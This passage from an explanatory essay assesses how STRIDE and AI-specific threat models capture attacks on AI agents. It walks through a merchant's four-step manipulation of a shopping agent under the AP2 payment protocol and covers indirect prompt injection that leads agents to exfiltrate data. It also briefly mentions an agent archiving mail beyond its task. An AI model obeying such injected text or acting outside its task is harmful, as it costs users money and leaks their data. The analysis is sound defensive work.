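The list is useful for threats that aren't specific to AI, such as forged invoices or a memory that shows one employee another's notes. It helps much less with threats that work through the model's behaviour. For each of these, the next table gives the closest question, what the analyst is likely to conclude, and a more specific question she could have asked.

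| Threat | Closest of the forty questions | Likely conclusion | More specific question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction hijacking | Elevation of privilege at the model | Only the application can call the model | Whose words reach the model, and what could it do if it obeyed them? |
| Context poisoning | Tampering with the documents or memory | Suppliers can upload false files, but only the application can write to the memory | Who is the original source of each thing the model reads, and does that person have authority over the matter? |
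| Inference from the model | Information disclosure at the model | An intruder could copy the model file, so it needs access controls | What did the model learn from, and who may query it? |
| Extraction through tools | Information disclosure from the documents or outgoing mail | Access checks protect the documents and encryption protects the mail | Can an outsider's text, private data and a way out meet in one session? |
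| Output manipulation | Tampering with the flow between application and employee | Encryption protects the answer on its way to her | Who or what acts on the answer, and what happens if it is wrong? |

Each conclusion is correct, though incomplete, so a reviewer with the same background would probably approve the analysis. The analyst comes closest to a complete finding on context poisoning. When she checks who could alter the documents, she learns that suppliers can upload to the shared folder. An experienced analyst would then consider whether an upload could cause a false contract summary.

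An analyst who already knew about prompt injection could find most of these threats with the same forty questions, but she would need to have learned about the attack elsewhere.

### What five more questions change

An analyst who asks whose words reach the model will identify the supplier, and then has to consider what the assistant could do for him. When she asks for the original source of a note in the memory, she traces it back to the email it summarises.

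The analyst may need only a minute to find out what the model was trained on. If the company uses a vendor's model unchanged, none of the company's mail is in the training data and she can move on. If the company fine-tuned the model on five years of mail, she discovers that every employee can query a model trained on that mail.

The question about extraction takes the analyst longer because she has to consider the whole diagram instead of one part. The question about who acts on the answer covers accidents as well as attacks, since the employee may overpay whether the supplier manipulated the assistant or the assistant misread a total.

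Still, none of these questions would lead her to an agent that archives mail nobody asked it to touch. A team might also spend so long on them that it hurries through the forty and misses the forged invoice.

Questions written with five threats in mind unsurprisingly lead to those threats. The exercise illustrates how an analyst could miss them, but it can't measure how often real analysts do. A better test would use threats that someone else has listed.

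### A valid signature on a manipulated purchase

*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) presents such a list for the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google introduced so that AI agents can shop and pay on their users' behalf. The analysis covers version 0.2, released in April 2026.

AP2 relies on mandates, which are signed records of what the user has authorised. If the user won't be present for the purchase, she approves an open mandate that sets limits, such as a maximum price and the permitted payees. Her shopping agent later signs a closed mandate for a specific purchase, and the other parties check it against those limits. The signatures let them detect any later change to a mandate, but don't protect the catalogue text, tool results or messages that the agent read before signing.

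In one of the attacks that Aviv and colleagues describe, a user asks for one camera costing no more than $50. Part of her shopping agent compares proposed mandates with her request. It used to escalate any amount above her limit, but a change to its prompt now lets it accept differences that the context seems to justify. A dishonest merchant takes advantage of this in four steps:

1. His catalogue claims that a $50 purchase may need authorisation for up to $80, and that the payee will be settled at checkout.
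2. His quotation tool returns a range of $50 to $80 and names no payee.
3. The shopping agent turns this into an open mandate with an $80 maximum and no restriction on who gets paid. The approval screen describes the difference as headroom, and the user approves.
4. He charges $80 for the same camera, and the agent signs.

Every signature is valid. Signing is a standard defence against tampering and repudiation, and it works here, because nobody altered the mandate and the user can't deny approving it. Her signature may even help the merchant in a dispute, since he can show that she agreed to $80. An analyst who checked only whether someone could forge or change a mandate would find nothing wrong.

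The attack depends on favourable conditions, including a weakened prompt and a user who accepts a higher limit than she asked for. Aviv and colleagues built their own test system because no complete public deployment of AP2 existed. They propose that the approval screen show the exact maximum and reject any maximum above the user's limit. Ordinary code can do both, regardless of how persuasive the catalogue is.

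Some of their other attacks don't require anyone to deceive a model. In one, a fraudster with a stolen card runs his own shopping agent and writes a low risk score into an unsigned field that the payment companies trust. In another, a payment provider stores credentials for many merchants without recording which merchant each belongs to, and gives one merchant the token of a rival's customer. These are familiar cases of tampering and information disclosure, which a conventional STRIDE analysis should be able to find.

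### Five runs of an automated STRIDE analysis

Aviv and colleagues used MAESTRO, the framework organised by layers, to identify the 48 threats in the AP2 catalogue. To see how many of them a STRIDE analysis would produce, they ran STRIDE-GPT, which uses a language model to write threat models, once for each of five ways of deploying AP2. The descriptions they gave it left out MAESTRO's terms and the titles of the catalogued threats.

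The program produced 124 threat scenarios. A different language model classified their coverage of each threat in the catalogue as full, partial or absent. Partial coverage meant that they captured the core failure and its effect but missed or generalised some detail specific to AP2.

| Family of threats | Full | Partial | Missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulating the agent's context or the mandate's meaning | 4 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
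| Making the wrong party appear to have authorised something | 5 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| Getting AP2 to trust illegitimate software, models or services | 5 | 4 | 4 | 13 |
| Reusing or changing the state of a transaction | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Hiding who was responsible, or losing the evidence | 2 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Total | 19 | 13 | 16 | 48 |

STRIDE-GPT covered 32 of the 48 threats at least partially (66.7%) and 19 fully (39.6%). A partial match may be enough for a team that wants a reminder to investigate further, but it is less useful to a developer who has to fix a particular field in a mandate.

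The program missed one of the nine threats about false authority, which resemble spoofing, and four of the seven about responsibility and evidence. STRIDE has a category for repudiation, so having a suitable category did not ensure that the program found the threats. The numbers are too small to establish which family is hardest to find. The paper reports the misses by family, so we can't tell whether the program found the manipulation behind the $80 camera.

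The 66.7% could be too low. Aviv and colleagues checked the matches that the judging model proposed, and changed one from full to partial, but did not similarly check the 16 threats it marked as missed. Two outside annotators confirmed that the 16 were valid threats and distinct from the ones the program had found. But they worked from the catalogue and AP2's documentation, not the program's output, so they could not have noticed a match that the judging model had overlooked.

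The figure could also be too high because the program received the same definitions of AP2's stages and security properties that the researchers had used for their catalogue. The program ran only once per deployment, so the results don't show how much they would vary between runs.

Using the catalogue as the benchmark also favours MAESTRO. All 124 scenarios matched at least one catalogued threat, so the program added no new threats, but the test can't count threats that both analyses missed. *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* (2025) proposes additions to MAESTRO's categories, including emotionally framed prompts and covert coordination between agents. The AP2 catalogue includes a related threat, in which one agent persuades another to lower its defences, but there is no reason to think the catalogue is complete.

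The larger problem is that the researchers did not test any other taxonomy in the same way. They excluded the official MAESTRO tool because their catalogue came from the same framework. ATFAA had no automated procedure, and they found no public software for STRIDE-AI or ASTRIDE with which they could reproduce an analysis. They compared a quick automated analysis with a detailed catalogue that people compiled, so some of the misses may come from the language model, the prompt or the difference in effort rather than from STRIDE.

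The result also does not show what an analyst who has never heard of prompt injection would find, because STRIDE-GPT used OpenAI's GPT-5.3, which had almost certainly learned about it in training.

Another experiment in the same paper suggests that what a team finds depends on how it checks a system as well as which list it uses. Aviv and colleagues built a scanner that examines source code, compares what different roles in a transaction expect, and tries attacks. In the version of AP2 with a marketplace, only the comparison between roles detected manipulation of the agent's context before signing. All three methods missed it in the version with several cooperating agents. This is consistent with the argument for tracing paths across a diagram, though the scanner ran only on the researchers' own test system.

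### Sorting 38 known threats

Giving a STRIDE label to a threat already described is much easier than finding the threat. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) lists 38 threats to systems that use MCP, the protocol through which servers supply tools to AI agents. It argues that existing frameworks don't cover these threats adequately, yet it assigns every one of them to at least one STRIDE category, and fifteen to two or three.

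They found the threats without using STRIDE, by considering what an adversary could "control, inject, forge, or exhaust" in each part of the protocol and what would follow for the model or the system. They then compared the candidates with other catalogues and kept only those that somebody had already demonstrated in a laboratory or in real use. The STRIDE labels therefore show that the categories are broad enough for known threats, which is the test of placement, but not that STRIDE would have led anyone to those threats.

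Even so, three of the four verbs match STRIDE categories closely, since injecting resembles tampering, forging resembles spoofing, and exhausting a resource is denial of service. Such general questions can evidently help people who already know how language models fail. Shen and colleagues asked them specifically about the text a model reads when it chooses a tool. The staff assistant's analyst had no reason to consider that text.

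Their labels also show how hard agreement is, even within one document. "Resource content poisoning", which covers files and web pages that contain embedded instructions, is labeled tampering. "Indirect prompt injection", which covers instructions embedded in external data that reaches the model through tools, is labeled information disclosure. The supplier's email fits both descriptions. If the company counted its threats by STRIDE category, the result would depend on which entry the tester picked.

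Data theft through a chain of tools has the same problem. The entry for chaining harmless tools to steal data is labelled tampering and denial of service, while the entry for stealing data through tool output is labelled information disclosure. A team that chose its defences from the first entry's labels might protect the integrity and availability of the tools but never restrict where data can go.

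*Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) also applies STRIDE to MCP, one component at a time. It lists a model's faulty outputs and unpredictable behaviour under denial of service because they disrupt the system, while the nearest entry in *MCP-38*, in which an attacker gradually shifts an agent's plans, is under tampering. It lists poor session management under information disclosure, while *MCP-38* lists session hijacking under spoofing and repudiation. The entries don't describe identical threats, so they can't be used to calculate a rate of disagreement, but the differences would make the two analyses hard to combine.

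The specific names in *MCP-38* are more useful than the STRIDE labels for checking what security software covers. Shen and colleagues checked five tools against their list. They report that the tools together cover at most 18 of the 38 threats, although their table names only ten different ones. None of the tools covers indirect prompt injection. A company that compared the tools by STRIDE category would not notice this, because some of them cover other threats labelled information disclosure.

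The same researchers later built software that assigns the labels automatically. In *MCPThreatHive*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) accept that STRIDE does not naturally capture attacks on a model's reasoning but still consider its categories useful for classification. They tested the software on a news article about an attack in which instructions in a public GitHub repository led an agent to take private data. The software correctly identified the techniques as indirect prompt injection and data exfiltration. It also assigned the STRIDE category of information disclosure, but the test could not show whether that was right because the experts' answer key covered only techniques. The researchers acknowledge that one known incident is not enough to measure accuracy.

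### Sixteen frameworks and 193 threats

A much larger comparison, *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026), gave 16 security frameworks one to three points on each of 193 threats to systems with several AI agents. The work of OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative ranked first, with 65.3% coverage.

The paper also claims that no framework covers a majority of any single category of threats. This contradicts the overall figure of 65.3% if "coverage" means the same thing in both claims. The overall figure is an average across the nine categories, so a framework that covers 65.3% of all the threats must cover at least that share of at least one category.

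The paper may use two standards, counting partial coverage in the 65.3% but requiring full coverage for the claim about majorities. A company choosing a framework should not assume that OWASP's material fully covers 65.3% of the threats.

Nguyen and colleagues wrote an 86-chapter description of multi-agent systems and prompted an AI model to find threats in each part, which produced about 1,700 candidates. A professional with an NVIDIA certificate in agentic AI reviewed them, and the researchers organised the results into 193 main items.

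The prompts required the model to explain why each threat differed from those already documented for single AI models, including in NIST publications. This is a sensible way to look for new threats, but it is harsh on existing frameworks, because their ranking doesn't reflect how well they cover prompt injection against a single assistant. The ranking is therefore of limited use to the company with the staff assistant, because that assistant is a single agent.

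Some of the items also have little to do with an attacker's aims, such as one about statistical significance tests, which become unreliable when a team runs many of them without correction. The two lowest average scores across the frameworks were 1.231 for unpredictable behaviour and 1.340 for data leakage. A security framework could reasonably leave out some of the items on unpredictable behaviour, but a low score on data leakage is more worrying.

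The paper's summary gives no results for STRIDE, so the comparison doesn't show that STRIDE does worse than OWASP's list. STRIDE would also be hard to score. One of the threats is an agent that uses up a shared quota so that other agents can't work, which is plainly denial of service. Another is an agent that makes its use of a tool look like another agent's, which is spoofing. A generous scorer would credit STRIDE with both, but a strict one would object that its categories mention neither quotas nor agents. The score would depend on whether the scorer was testing if known threats fit the categories or if the categories help analysts find the threats in the first place.

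For the same reason, the 65.3% doesn't mean that an analyst who uses OWASP's material will find 65.3% of these threats. She may skip a page, fail to connect a general warning to her own system, or notice a threat that the text never mentions.

### Errors and disagreement among analysts

People who use STRIDE also miss threats in software without AI. In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (2015), Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen had 57 master's students in computer science apply STRIDE to a conventional system. The students listed relatively few incorrect threats but overlooked many real ones.

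If people using STRIDE also overlook many threats in ordinary software, STRIDE-GPT probably missed some of the 16 threats for reasons unrelated to AI. The misses alone therefore don't show that AI has made STRIDE obsolete. To isolate the effect of AI, researchers would need the same analysts to examine a conventional system and an AI application of similar size. Students have less experience than the professionals who usually do this work, so their results may overstate how much a company's own team would miss.

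Measuring whether analysts choose the right category is harder, because someone has to decide which category is right. In *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security*, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2025) asked five language models to classify six threats to 5G mobile networks. They prompted each model in four ways, with or without examples and with or without web search, which gave 20 answers per threat.

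In one threat, an attacker impersonates the part of the network that lets phones join. All 20 answers included spoofing, but the answer key listed only information disclosure, because the attacker obtains the user's identity. The researchers suggest that the models' answers reflect the network's perspective, while the key reflects the user's. Both views are reasonable, but the scoring counted spoofing as an error.

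For eavesdropping, nearly all the answers listed only information disclosure. The answer key also included spoofing and tampering, because an eavesdropper can use what they learn for further attacks. In another threat, a phone supplies false information about which part of the network it should use. The standards body 3GPP had classified this as elevation of privilege, but most answers chose spoofing. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro included elevation of privilege under all four kinds of prompt.

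AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy admit that their answer key may not be the only correct one. Much of the measured error is therefore disagreement over whose perspective to use and how far to follow an attack. Analysts face the same choices with a hijacked assistant, where one may label the forged authority and another the stolen document. Newer models would probably do better on many tasks, but matching the key would still depend on guessing which perspective it reflects.

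Analysts can agree well when they have a detailed procedure. Aviv and colleagues asked eight people from universities and industry to each assess 15 of 25 AP2 threats on 21 factors, then calculated severity from their answers. Pairs of raters arrived at the same severity band 92.3% of the time.

Some of that agreement could be luck, since there are only a few bands. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.80, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.52 to 0.98. The raters were also given written descriptions of the threats, so the experiment didn't test whether they would have found the threats themselves or put them in the same STRIDE category. It does suggest that breaking one broad judgement into smaller questions can help people agree. An analyst classifying the supplier's email could likewise record separately whose authority the assistant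 misused, what it disclosed and what let the instruction through, instead of choosing a single label.

Researchers could test whether a taxonomy helps people discover AI threats by giving two groups of analysts the staff assistant's diagram and the same amount of time. One group would use the forty STRIDE questions, and the other would use those plus the five more specific ones. Independent experts would then judge every threat without knowing which group wrote it. They should count conventional threats too, because the second group might find the hijacked email but miss the forged invoice.
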